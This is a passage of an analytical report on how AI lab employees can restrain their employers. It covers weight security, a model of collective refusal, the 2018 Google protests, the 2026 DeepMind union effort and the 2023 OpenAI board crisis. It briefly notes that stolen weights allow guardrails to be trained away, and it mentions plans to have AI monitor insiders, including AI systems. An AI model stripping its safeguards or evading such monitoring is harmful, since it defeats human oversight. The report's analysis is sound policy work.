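# Insider staff as a check on AI developers

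## What the people who run an AI developer's systems know, and how it could restrain the developer

An AI developer, or lab, is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or xAI, that trains and runs the most capable AI models. These companies own or rent very large numbers of chips, and they rely on engineers who can start a training run, work out why it has failed, and deploy or withdraw the finished model. Part of what these engineers know is recorded in manuals and code. The rest is only in their heads, and for some tasks only a few people in the company may have that knowledge.

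That dependence gives employees a possible check on their employer. If the head of a lab wanted to use a model illegally, or to release one that the company's own testers thought unsafe, the employees needed to do the work could refuse. They could also refuse a government that took over the lab. Insider leverage is the power employees have over a decision because carrying it out without them would be slow, expensive or impossible. Google staff used some of this leverage in 2018, as did OpenAI staff in 2023, and employees of AI companies have tried again in 2026.

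Most employees' leverage comes from doing part of the work that turns chips and data into a running model, so how much they have depends on how that work is done. They lack the formal power to stop a project that a board or a regulator might have.

### From chips to a running model

During training, a program repeatedly adjusts a set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model's outputs improve. The finished weights are, for practical purposes, the model, so anyone with the file and enough computing power can run it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research organisation RAND, described them as the "crown jewels" of an AI organisation's work. Its first author, Sella Nevo, explained why in an interview published as *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). By the estimates he cited, GPT-4 cost $78 million to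 train and Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Someone with the weights can also ignore the developer's monitoring and train away the guardrails that make a model decline dangerous requests.

But running the file takes compute, meaning chips, networks and data centres, and people who know how to use them. Nevo called the expertise needed to run a stolen model "fairly small potatoes" compared with the expertise needed to make one. Employees who want to stop their company building its next model therefore have far more to withhold than employees who want to stop it using the one already on its servers.

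The know-how for the next model is also harder to keep in one place. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report, contrasts weights, which a company can keep on a few guarded servers, with "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design know-how that improve AI systems. A training recipe, in the report's example, exists at once as code, internal documents and its developers' knowledge, and it is useful to a thief only if the thief has the compute, data and engineering talent to carry it out. The report is concerned with spies and criminals, but an employer whose engineers have walked out is in a similar position, because it has the recipe, compute and data but is short of engineering talent.

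Work on a new model starts with the cluster, the thousands of linked chips on which training runs. Cluster engineers have to keep the chips working together, and what worked for one model may not work for the next. In remarks reproduced on the web page *GPT 4.5*, Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said that OpenAI could not have trained GPT-4.5 on precisely the same software stack as GPT-4. No single cluster had enough compute for the run, so his colleagues had to spread it over several and bring many streams of work together in a short time.

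The next stage is pretraining, the long run in which the model learns from most of its data. Researchers choose the settings and engineers watch for faults, some of which are silent. In the GPT-4.5 run, a rare fault in a summing routine produced wrong results without causing a crash, and engineers needed a lot of debugging to isolate it, according to *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, a summary by Weights & Biases, a firm that sells machine-learning tools. Someone who has dealt with a bug like that knows where to look next time. Few engineers record this knowledge in full, and even fewer record their failed experiments. In their scheme for sorting experts' remarks, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues counted knowing what does not work as part of an insight.

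After pretraining, researchers shape how the model behaves, for instance by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate answers and the model learns to give answers they prefer. This post-training typically costs little, according to the same RAND paper. A few researchers with access to the weights can therefore change a model a lot, for better or worse, and may not be delayed if their colleagues refuse to help.

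Safety staff test the model for danger and design safeguards for it. They may know more than anyone about what could go wrong, but a model will run even if nobody has tested it, so their refusal stops a release only where company rules or the law require their approval.

Deployment means serving the model to customers or to teams inside the company. Inference engineers make the trained model run fast and cheaply enough to use, security engineers control who can access the weights, and on-call staff respond when the service goes down. If all of these people stopped work at once, the model might keep running for a while, but faults would then build up with nobody to fix them. Nobody knows how long that would take, and it surely varies between companies.

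Some of the relevant people work outside the developer. In an October 2023 post, quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, OpenAI said it gave the weights of its unreleased models to nobody outside the company except its partner Microsoft. If a partner holds a copy of the weights, its engineers may be able to run the model even when the developer's own staff refuse to.

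Estimates of how many people the work takes cover only parts of it. Nevo said in 2024 that even at the labs that took security most seriously, hundreds of people had access to the weights and in some sense needed it: model developers, infrastructure developers, and interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside a model. Training can take far fewer. Alex Paino, who led the machine-learning side of GPT-4.5's pretraining, indicated that OpenAI could by then have redone GPT-4 with perhaps five to ten people, Windows Central reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is no longer "compute-constrained"*. His colleague Daniel Selsam said that just finding out someone else has done something makes it "immensely easier".

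A company may need many particular people for work at the frontier, but far fewer once it has done that work and built the lessons into tools. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, and they note that some technical advantages last only weeks. An engineer's private know-how probably becomes outdated quickly too, unless she keeps working. The amount of know-how also matters. An engineer has almost no hold over the company if she can explain what she knows to a colleague in one conversation, but the builders of a pipeline with tens of thousands of lines of code have much more if only they understand it.

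### Access, skill, information and authority

People who say that engineers "control" an AI system tend to conflate four things that different people may hold. Access is permission to reach a system or a file. Skill is the ability to do something useful with that access. Information about danger covers what the model can do and what the employer intends to do with it. Authority is the recognised right to decide.

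Access to a model's weights comes in degrees. Nevo pointed out that, in a sense, everybody who uses a chatbot already has access to its weights, through an interface that only lets them put questions to the model. He proposed comparable limits for staff. Some would run only programs that security experts had approved. Others could run their own code, but with a cap on how much data might leave the secure server (he mentioned 100 bits per second). The few researchers who must handle the weights freely would do so in an isolated room. Hundreds of people could then keep doing their jobs, while very few could copy the model. In 2025 Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* described another limit, two-person control, under which no employee can open the weights alone.

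Access, skill, knowledge of the dangers and authority can easily belong to different people. A chief executive could give himself every permission in the company and still be unable to repair a stalled training run. The engineer who can repair it may never have seen the results of a danger test, so she has no particular reason to refuse to work on that run. A safety researcher may have seen the results but have no part in running anything. Authority usually lies with executives and the board, or with a government if one takes over, and an employee does not acquire it by having access, skill or knowledge.

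Security measures change who knows what, which affects how far staff can restrain a developer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out five levels of protection for know-how, centred on compartmentalisation, or dividing secrets so that few people know all of them. At the second level, this is an informal habit of telling people only what they need to know. At the fifth, nobody may work across the most sensitive compartments, and staff may have to accept limits on travel and perhaps live on site. Compartmentalisation can increase insiders' leverage, because fewer people can do the work in each compartment and each of them is harder to replace. It can also reduce their leverage, because an engineer inside one compartment may not know what the whole project is for. The second effect is probably stronger, since staff cannot refuse a misuse they do not recognise, and the company can reduce the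 first effect by training more people for a compartment.

### Objecting, refusing and leaving

An employee who learns of something wrong can object to her manager, work slowly, refuse the work, report the problem to someone with the power to act, or quit. The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) is the standard account of such choices. Exit is leaving an organisation, and voice is trying to change it from within by complaint or protest. The threat of leaving gives weight to a complaint, but people may not bother to complain where leaving is easy. Those who care most about quality are often the first to leave, though loyalty keeps some of them in the organisation long enough to argue.

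Leading AI engineers can usually leave easily because rivals want to hire them. Their departure sets the employer back, at least until it finds replacements, but they lose their access and their view of what the company is doing. They may also take their know-how to a competitor. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list former employees among the ways secrets get out. An engineer who quits one lab over safety and joins another slows the first but may speed up its competitor.

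Objecting is voice, and so is whistleblowing, which means reporting wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. Refusal doesn't fit neatly into either of Hirschman's terms. The employee stays in her job and gives her reasons, but withdraws her labour from one task, which is a limited form of exit. Delay is harder to judge. It is voice if an engineer openly insists on another week of tests, but deception if she pretends that the tests are failing.

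Refusal, as a check on a developer, means openly declining to do a task. It differs from sabotage, which means damaging a system or secretly altering it, and from theft, which means taking out weights or secrets. Security teams have reason to fear insiders of every kind, and both RAND reports place disgruntled employees in the same band of attackers as world-renowned criminal hacking groups. But an open refusal leaves the system as it was, and managers know who declined and why, so they can argue, give way or find someone else. After sabotage, nobody can be sure what the system will do. Theft is even worse as a safety measure, because it can put a dangerous model in the hands of people whom nobody supervises.

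Even so, the motives for refusal and theft overlap. Nevo described how intelligence services recruit insiders by building a story around what a person already believes. In one of his examples, an employee thinks AI is very dangerous and should go slower, and a recruiter persuades them that leaking the weights would take away the companies' financial incentive. The employee then steals for a hostile state out of the same conscience that might have led them to refuse.

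Theft also takes fewer people than refusal, since one employee can steal the weights but it hardly ever takes just one refusing to restrain the developer. Nevo asked listeners to imagine 50 employees, each of whom the chief executive is 98% sure would not steal the weights. If the 50 act independently, the chance that none of them steals is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36% (he gives 37%), which leaves nearly a two-thirds chance of a leak.

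### How many refusals it takes

A small model shows why. It is this report's own illustration and rests on no data. Suppose that *n* people in a company can do a piece of work and that the work needs *k* of them. Refusal blocks the work only if fewer than *k* people comply, which means that at least *n* − *k* + 1 must refuse. If each person refuses with probability *r*, independently of the others, the chance of a block is

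$$P(\text{block})=\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\binom{n}{i}(1-r)^{i}\,r^{\,n-i}$$

The sum adds the chance that nobody complies to the chance that exactly one person does, and so on up to *k* − 1.

| People able to do the work (*n*) | People the work needs (*k*) | Chance that each refuses (*r*) | Refusals that would block it | Chance of a block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 50% | 8 | about 5% |
| 4 | 3 | 50% | 2 | about 69% |
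| 10 | 3 | 90% | 8 | about 93% |
| 50 | 3 | 90% | 48 | about 11% |

If a job needs three people and ten are able to do it, eight must refuse to block it. If each person is equally likely to refuse or agree, the chance of that is about one in twenty. With only four capable people, two refusals are enough, and the chance rises to 69% even though each person is no more likely to refuse. A pool of ten reaches a similar chance only if each person is much more likely to refuse. In a pool of fifty, even a 90% refusal rate usually fails to block the job, because an average of five people would still be willing to do it.

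The refusers' odds improve somewhat when work has to pass through several teams. If five separate teams were each in the position of the ten people at 50%, there would be about a one in four chance that at least one team would block its part.

The least realistic assumption is that people decide independently. Colleagues talk, sign letters together and watch what their friends do. In the extreme case, where all ten make the same decision, with an even chance either way, the chance of a block rises from 5% to 50%. For the team of four, it falls from 69% to 50%. So acting together helps most where the employer has many people to choose from, as large labs often do, based on Nevo's figure of hundreds with access to the weights.

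The model also leaves out what leaders can do. They can hire and promote people who are likely to comply, or quietly give a task to three engineers they trust, so that the other seven never hear of it and can't refuse. They can also train more people. If the company with four capable people trains six more, the staff's chance of a block drops from 69% to 5%. *k* is not fixed either. Paino's remark about GPT-4 suggests how far it can fall within one or two generations of models, and AI systems may eventually take over much of the operators' work.

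For these reasons, the effect is often a delay rather than a block. A delay can still be worth having because it gives a board, a court or a regulator some weeks to act, if any of them is willing.

### Whether a few engineers should have this power

If a handful of cluster engineers can stop a company or a government from using a very important technology, they hold power without being accountable to voters or shareholders, even if they mean well. They may also be wrong. They may have seen one alarming test result but not the other thirty-nine, or simply share the politics of their friends. Engineers who can block an unlawful use can also block an urgent security fix or a lawful instruction from an elected government.

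However, refusing to act differs from taking control. An engineer cannot use the model against anyone by declining a task. She declines openly and at some risk to herself, and her employer can still look for someone else to do it. In a large team, she cannot block the work unless most of her colleagues agree with her. The leader she opposes needs only a few willing people to carry out a decision that may affect millions. Like the staff, the executives of a private company are not elected by voters.

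The reply is convincing for a specific task that nobody has begun. It is less convincing for systems already in service, where stopping may harm people, for instance if a hospital relies on the model. It is weaker still when employees attach demands, because employees who refuse all work until the company changes a policy are trying to govern the company, not just declining a task. The reply fails altogether for sabotage, since a saboteur takes control of part of the system and conceals having done so.

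Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that, once AI systems can automate or dramatically speed up research in fields such as AI itself, developers should be able to make a strong case that even malicious insiders could not use those systems to do catastrophic harm. The recommended controls would apply to everyone, including the chief executive and the most privileged technical employees. Anthropic presents this as advice to the whole industry and says it cannot commit to following it alone. For itself, the company plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for worrying behaviour by insiders, both people and AI systems. Such logs could expose a saboteur, or an executive who bypassed the rules. They could also help managers identify early which staff are likely to refuse work, though they could not make an unwilling engineer do it. Their effect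 therefore depends a lot on who reads them.

### What to ask of each case

The disputes between AI companies and their staff since 2018 differ in what was at stake and in how they ended. The number of people the work needed, the number of others who could have done it, and the time a newcomer would have taken to learn the job all help to explain these differences. So do whether the staff knew about the work while they could still refuse to do it, and whether they acted together or one at a time. It also matters how the employer could respond, whether by dismissing them, meeting their demands, handing the task to a partner or waiting for them to leave.

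## How Google engineers declined to build a security feature for military work in 2018

In early 2018 a group of senior engineers in Google's cloud division refused to build a security feature the company wanted for military customers, and management postponed it. Colleagues called the engineers the Group of Nine. Few cases test insider leverage so directly, because the engineers simply declined one task and gave their reasons. Nearly everything public about the case comes from Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018), whose reporters spoke to four current and former employees. The four stayed anonymous and would not name the engineers, and Google declined to comment.

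### The air gap

A cloud provider normally runs many customers' work on the same machines. An air gap physically separates one customer's computers from the rest, so an agency's data sits on hardware nobody else uses. Michael Carter of the security firm Coalfire told Bloomberg that Amazon and Microsoft could point to a particular rack of machines and tell an agency that the rack was theirs. On classified networks, the term usually also means that the machines have no connection to the internet or the provider.

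Experts disagreed about how much security the feature added. Jim Reavis, who ran an industry group called the Cloud Security Alliance, thought much of the benefit was "psychological". But GeekWire reported at the time that military and intelligence customers required the feature, so Google needed it even if it added little security.

The United States government certifies cloud services through its FedRAMP programme. In March 2018 Google announced a "Moderate" approval, which was enough for almost 80% of government cloud contracts. Amazon and Microsoft had "High" approvals, which let them hold sensitive or classified data and sell to customers such as the Central Intelligence Agency. To get these approvals, both had set up a separate government cloud, and an air gap was a critical part of it. Without an air gap, Google might be left at "Moderate", according to Engadget's *Google staff reportedly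 refused to work on government security tool* (2018). It would then struggle to win parts of the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a Pentagon cloud contract worth at least $10 billion.

The engineers did not think Google should use its technology to help the government wage war. Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive, heard their objections and said the company would postpone the air gap feature, according to one of Bloomberg's sources. Another source said the group had reduced the feature's scope. Both accounts may be true, but a reduced feature could still have gone ahead. In June Bloomberg could not establish whether Google had dropped the air gap or meant to build it over the engineers' objections.

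It is odd that the refusal worked, because nine engineers in a large cloud division were far too few to block the work by themselves. Bloomberg described the feature as "not technically very difficult", and Google could easily have found other engineers to build it.

The nine engineers' standing in the company is a better explanation than scarce skill. Bloomberg described them as influential, and like-minded colleagues treated them as heroes. If Google had overruled them, it could have lost the nine and perhaps some of their admirers, at a time when staff were already angry about another military contract. In 2013, after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance, several engineers threatened to resign over allegations that Google had helped with it, and a former executive recalled that Hölzle voiced support for them. He may have sympathised with the nine as well, or had his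 own reasons to wait, but Bloomberg's article doesn't include an explanation from him.

If this reading is right, the nine engineers had leverage because Google wanted to keep its best engineers happy. Such leverage can work for a very small group, but it lasts only while the employer values its staff's goodwill more than the contract.

### The petition against Project Maven

The other military contract was Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to analyse drone footage. Google had signed up in 2017, but most staff outside the cloud unit didn't hear of it until five months later, in February 2018. More than 4,000 people, roughly 5% of full-time staff, then signed a petition against it. About a dozen resigned in May, according to iTWire's *Google coders refuse to build tech for military projects*.

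Staff were angry about the secrecy as well as the drones. Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told them the contract was worth $9 million. Later reports put the expected revenue at $15 million, growing to as much as $250 million. In June Greene admitted in an internal email that her figure had been wrong. She explained that she had not corrected it earlier because she expected the correction to leak and set off more press coverage. Tyler Breisacher, a developer who left in April, said management seemed surprised by how controversial the work was.

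Google gave way on Maven and said it would not renew the contract. On 7 June 2018 it published AI principles in which it committed not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. The principles did not rule out selling to the military, and Google kept pursuing other Defense Department cloud contracts.

The protesters therefore got a promise about future work, while Google completed the existing contract. Google left Maven in 2019. Its staff had changed what the company did, but they did not stop the Pentagon from analysing drone footage with AI. The project continued without Google, and the military has reportedly used it for targeting in the war with Iran, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*.

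### Scarce skill or numbers

Nine engineers got the security feature postponed, while the Maven protest took more than 4,000 signatures and some resignations. The engineers had far more effect per person, but the protest won the larger concession, a written policy on weapons that covered the whole company and lasted more than six years.

The engineers' boycott is hard to separate from the wider protests that ended Google's part in Maven. Bloomberg's sources called the boycott a catalyst for those protests. They may have overstated this, since staff who admired the nine engineers had reason to give them credit, and thousands of people might have signed the petition anyway once they knew about the drones. The protests probably helped the boycott too, because without them Hölzle could have given the air gap to another team at much less risk.

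Google's withdrawal from the JEDI competition in October 2018 suggests that both the protest and the engineers' refusal mattered. Google told the press that it could not be sure the work would fit its AI principles, and that parts of the contract fell outside its existing government certifications. The first reason came from the protest. The second may have come partly from the engineers' refusal, though it is unclear how much.

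Google might have failed to win JEDI anyway. Amazon and Microsoft already had their certificates, and even a willing team might not have finished an air gap and got it approved in time to bid that autumn. A company that expects to lose may also find it convenient to cite its principles. Only Google's internal plans from early 2018 could show when it would have built the feature if the nine engineers had agreed, and Google has never published them. Losing JEDI also didn't cost Google much, because the Pentagon cancelled the contract in 2021 and replaced it with one split among several providers.

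### How long the concessions lasted

Google did later build an air gap. In October 2021 it announced Google Distributed Cloud, including a version that customers can run on their own premises with no connection to Google. The engineers' refusal therefore delayed the feature by at most about three and a half years, and possibly much less, since Google may have resumed work well before the announcement. The Next Web reported that Google also won a share of the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, the $9 billion contract that replaced JEDI.

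Later protests achieved less. In 2021 Google and Amazon took on a $1.2 billion contract, Project Nimbus, to supply the Israeli government with cloud computing. Google employees who opposed it held sit-ins in 2024, and the company fired some of them. AI Directory, citing a report by The Verge, put the number at more than 50.

The sit-in protesters were easier to fire than the engineers who refused work in 2018, because they broke workplace rules by occupying offices and weren't withholding any particular skill. But Google's attitude had probably hardened too. In 2018 its executives met objectors and changed plans, whereas in 2024 they showed other employees that they could be fired for protesting.

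In February 2025 Google removed its written commitment on weapons and surveillance from its public website, as Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise* recounts. No outside body had a say, because the principles were Google's own policy and Google could rewrite them. Employees had been able to cite the principles to hold the company to its word, but they had no way to enforce them.

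By April 2026 Google was negotiating with the Pentagon over the use of Gemini, its main family of AI models, on classified networks. More than 580 employees signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, to refuse. They included senior researchers at Google DeepMind and over 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents. Their main argument was that Google cannot monitor how anyone uses its models on an air-gapped network, which has no outside connection, so trust in the customer would be the only safeguard against autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. This added to the objection the nine engineers had raised in 2018, which was to helping the military.

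Google signed anyway. Its agreement allows "any lawful use", according to Engadget's *Google’s Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize*. The agreement reportedly excludes domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control", but gives Google no right to veto the government's decisions. OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon accepted comparable terms. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products.

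The letter eventually gathered more than 600 names, which is less than 1% of even the 80,000 or so full-time staff that Bloomberg's percentage implies Google had in 2018. The signatories, some of them very senior, asked Pichai to refuse the work but did not announce that they would refuse it themselves. The stakes had also risen. Maven had brought in $15 million at most when Google gave it up, while by 2026 the Pentagon had Gemini available to 3 million personnel and could turn to several rival suppliers.

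### The union at Google DeepMind

After the letter failed, some of DeepMind's London staff turned to collective bargaining to seek what petitions had not won them. In May 2026 the Communication Workers Union (CWU) announced that 98% of its members at DeepMind had voted to seek recognition, under which Google would negotiate with the union on their behalf. Only existing union members took part, though headlines called it a vote to unionise. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that "there has been no vote to unionize". The CWU and another union, Unite, wanted to represent about 1,000 people.

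They wanted Google to stop the US and Israeli militaries from using its AI, restore the pledge it had deleted, set up an independent ethics body and give each employee the right to decline work on moral grounds. Gizmodo's *DeepMind Workers Vote to Unionize Following Google’s Pentagon AI Deal* also lists stronger protection for whistleblowers among the demands. In a statement carried by ZNetwork's *AI Workers Against the War Machine*, union members pointed to Anthropic as proof that a lab could turn the Pentagon down.

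Google refused to recognise the unions voluntarily on 20 May but agreed to talks through a state-backed conciliation service. Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) explained that this gave the two sides 20 working days for talks, which they could extend. If talks failed, the unions could ask the Central Arbitration Committee, an independent public body, to impose recognition.

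By 1 December 2026 the unions still had no recognition, and a ballot of the whole London office was approaching. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that the union will negotiate for about 1,200 employees if more people vote yes than no. In November Google had let a different union, Prospect, recruit among about 7,000 of its other UK staff, saying this was to comply with new employment law. That agreement excludes DeepMind, where a separate arrangement is expected, according to UA.News' *Google to grant union access to 7,000 employees*.

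Even if the unions win the ballot, they may not get the right to refuse work. Steinhorn reports that Google's lawyers argue staff can bargain over hours and holiday pay but not over which contracts they work on. The unions' own formal claim is hardly wider, since Unite the Union's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* asks for bargaining over "Pay, Hours & Holidays". According to *Trade Union Recognition* (2026), a guide by the law firm Lewis Silkin, an employer and a union can agree to bargain over the allocation of work too, but a union can force recognition only for limited purposes. Most collective agreements in Britain are "binding in honour only", so if Google granted a right to refuse and later ignored it, the union's main remedy would be industrial action.

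If Google let engineers decline military work without risking their jobs, more of them presumably would. But in an office of 1,200, Google could probably find enough willing engineers to do the work instead, so the right would help engineers follow their consciences more than it would restrain the company.

The campaign has also considered "research strikes", in which staff would stop work expected to significantly improve core products such as Gemini. This would hurt Google more, because it is racing other labs and cannot quickly replace the researchers. According to Steinhorn, DeepMind worries enough about losing people that it has had no layoffs in years. Steinhorn's sources were two anonymous union supporters and a former researcher, Sofia Liguori. All three have an interest in making the staff look strong, though the point about scarce talent is plausible. However, a research strike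 would mostly delay the next model, and the Pentagon could keep using the current one.

Some of these employees, including Liguori, have little they can withhold. She had spent three years applying machine learning to electricity grids, so she had no military task to decline. She organised a demonstration, used sick leave and holiday to stop working after Google announced the Pentagon deal, and resigned in October 2026. She also published her employment contract, which barred researchers from criticising DeepMind for life. Steinhorn reports that the company is now looking to amend that clause in existing contracts. Liguori had no such success on the military work, and she concluded that petitions were not enough. "We should have gone on strike this year," she said in an interview quoted in HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*. She told Steinhorn that she was not claiming a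 strike was close.

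## How OpenAI's staff overturned a board decision in November 2023

In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, almost every employee threatened to quit, and less than two days after that threat the directors took him back. Unlike the Google protesters, who had tried to restrain their management, OpenAI's staff wanted their boss returned, and they overruled the board that was meant to restrain the company.

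OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit in 2015 and later added a company that could raise money from investors. The nonprofit's board controlled that company, and the board's directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders, according to TIME. A majority of the directors could remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, without warning. By autumn 2023, several directors had left and six remained: Altman, his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

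### From the firing to the return

At about noon California time on Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders removed Altman. Their public statement said he had not been "consistently candid" with the board but gave no examples. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Brockman resigned within hours, and three senior researchers followed him.

Over the weekend investors pressed for Altman's return, and on Sunday he and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, but the talks failed. Late that night the board appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch, while Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, hired Altman to lead a new research team, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Microsoft hired the ex-CEO of OpenAI* (2023).

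In a letter released on Monday 20 November, staff told the directors that they were "incapable of overseeing OpenAI" and threatened to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. Tech Monitor (2023) reported an early count of 505 signatures from a staff of 700. *OpenAI staff threaten to quit in favor of Microsoft*, by Vance, Ludlow and Savov of Bloomberg, reported about 600 of roughly 770. By the end of the day 747 of 770 had signed, or 97%, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), though other accounts give 745. Murati and Sutskever both signed, and Sutskever said publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the firing.

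The board relented late on Tuesday, and Altman was chief executive again by Wednesday. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their seats. D'Angelo kept his, and the technology executive Bret Taylor and the economist Lawrence Summers joined the board. Altman and Brockman did not regain their seats. Altman also agreed to an internal investigation.

### Why the threat was credible

When OpenAI's staff threatened to resign together, they already had an employer that would take all of them. In their letter, quoted in SBS's *OpenAI is in crisis*, they wrote that Microsoft had "assured us that there are positions for all OpenAI employees". People who make such a threat usually have to find jobs separately, and the group breaks up.

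According to court filings reported in Slashdot's *The Microsoft-OpenAI Files*, Microsoft's lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary by Saturday, with papers ready to file on Monday morning, and the company had estimated that absorbing OpenAI's team would cost roughly $25 billion. That is about $32 million per employee, though the estimate may have covered more than pay. Salesforce was also recruiting OpenAI's staff, according to *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (Jones, 2023).

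Microsoft could also offer OpenAI's staff what they needed to continue their work. It supplied OpenAI's compute, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, later testified that it could not have built separate supercomputers for itself and OpenAI, so he had wanted Microsoft to have access to the partnership's intellectual property, GeekWire reported. With that compute and intellectual property, OpenAI's engineers could probably have resumed much the same work within weeks.

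If everyone who signed had left, the board would have kept the 23 people who had not, along with the company's name and contracts. Murati testified that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). Nadella told the court he had been "very worried that the employees were going to leave en masse" (The Indian Express, *OpenAI board drama, ‘amateur city’*).

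The directors did look for other people who could do the work. In an October 2025 deposition, Sutskever described a proposal made that weekend for OpenAI to merge with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over. Anthropic was one of the few companies with engineers who could have kept OpenAI's research going. Sutskever opposed the merger and remembered the other directors as much more favourable, but Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks ended quickly.

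Nobody knows how many of the signatories would have left. Signing required little of them, and they wrote of joining Microsoft "should we choose to". But the directors could not find out without risking the whole company.

Toner may have been willing to take that risk. Sutskever recalled that executives told the board at a meeting that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. He said Toner replied that it would be consistent. A director who holds that view has little reason to fear a walkout. But Microsoft's offer weakened her position, because if OpenAI had collapsed, the same people would have continued its work at Microsoft, where the nonprofit's directors had no authority.

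### Why the board fired Altman

Many people assumed at first that the directors had acted out of fear of AI. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, wrote in The Information that their "religion of 'effective altruism'", a movement much concerned with catastrophic risks, could have delayed the benefits of AI. Some press reports suggested that a discovery from Q*, a secret research project on mathematical reasoning, had alarmed the directors.

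Testimony in *Musk v. Altman* supports a less dramatic explanation. Elon Musk, another OpenAI founder, had sued over its change into a profit-making business, and the trial opened in Oakland in April 2026. According to Fortune (2026), Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour to do with Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight". McCauley said the directors doubted they could trust what Altman told them.

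Much of the evidence against Altman came from a 52-page memo that Sutskever had written at the outside directors' request. Sutskever began it by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He had considered Altman's removal for at least a year, and had waited until most of the board was no longer obviously friendly with Altman.

Safety was a factor, mainly as a question of whether Altman told the truth about safety procedures. Murati testified that he had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that she said no when asked whether she thought he was telling the truth. Shivon Zilis, a former director, recalled the board's "extreme concern" that OpenAI had prepared to release ChatGPT without any communication with it.

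The case against Altman also had weaknesses. Sutskever got most or all of his screenshots from Murati and didn't check her accounts with the other people involved. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He also thought the board was inexperienced and had rushed the process.

Secrecy helped the directors win the vote, but it also contributed to their losing control of the company. Sutskever kept the memo from Altman because he expected Altman to respond to the board's discussions by trying to "find a way to make them disappear", and he sent it using a form of disappearing email because he feared leaks. Altman would almost certainly have heard of the decision if the directors had prepared the staff for it. Without that preparation, hundreds of employees learned of the firing from a short statement that explained almost nothing. Sutskever had not expected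 them to feel strongly about it either way.

Several of these witnesses had interests of their own. Murati and Sutskever now run rival AI companies, and Sutskever still has a financial stake in OpenAI and believed the company was probably paying his legal fees. In May 2026 the jury found for OpenAI because Musk had sued too late, so the verdict doesn't settle who was right about Altman.

### How so many people came to sign

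Some of the staff admired Altman, and many must have been angry at a decision nobody would explain to them. They also had money at stake. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was leading a share purchase that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion and included employees' shares. Staff of a private company cannot sell their shares on a stock exchange, so they may wait years for such a chance. The firing put the sale in doubt, but it went ahead after Altman returned.

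It is hard to tell how much the staff's financial stake mattered. Anyone with shares had a reason to want the crisis resolved on terms investors would accept. But a mass departure could have made those shares nearly worthless, leaving employees with the loss unless Microsoft compensated the people it hired. Sutskever testified that he had not been concerned about his own equity, though on his lawyer's instruction he would not say what it was worth.

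Colleagues also applied pressure. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher who did not sign the letter, agreed that the board should resign but objected to details of the text. He later said there had been pressure to sign. Toner said in 2024 that many employees had feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. The pressure probably grew during the day. The first few hundred signatories took some risk by opposing the board, but once 700 of 770 had signed, it was riskier not to sign. The share of staff who held a strong view of their own was therefore lower than the final 97%.

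According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say "There's been an evil coup". Her evidence on this is second-hand. Altman was reportedly at his house in San Francisco, planning his return with help from a communications consultant, lawyers and former staff.

Microsoft's role is disputed. Nadella denied in court that Microsoft had pressured the board to restore Altman, Republic World's *'Amateur City'* reported. But he acknowledged helping Altman return, according to Daily Tribune's *Musk-OpenAI clash pulls in Microsoft* (2026), which cited the New York Times. Text messages shown at the trial support at least that acknowledgment. In them, Altman, Nadella and two other Microsoft executives discussed who should sit on OpenAI's new board. GeekWire reported, after the court released the names, that one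 of the executives, Kevin Scott, gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business during the Maven protests.

The revolt was less spontaneous than it looked that Monday, though this doesn't mean the employees' anger was insincere. The people encouraging the revolt were much better at reaching the staff than the directors were.

### Oversight defeated, or a mistake corrected

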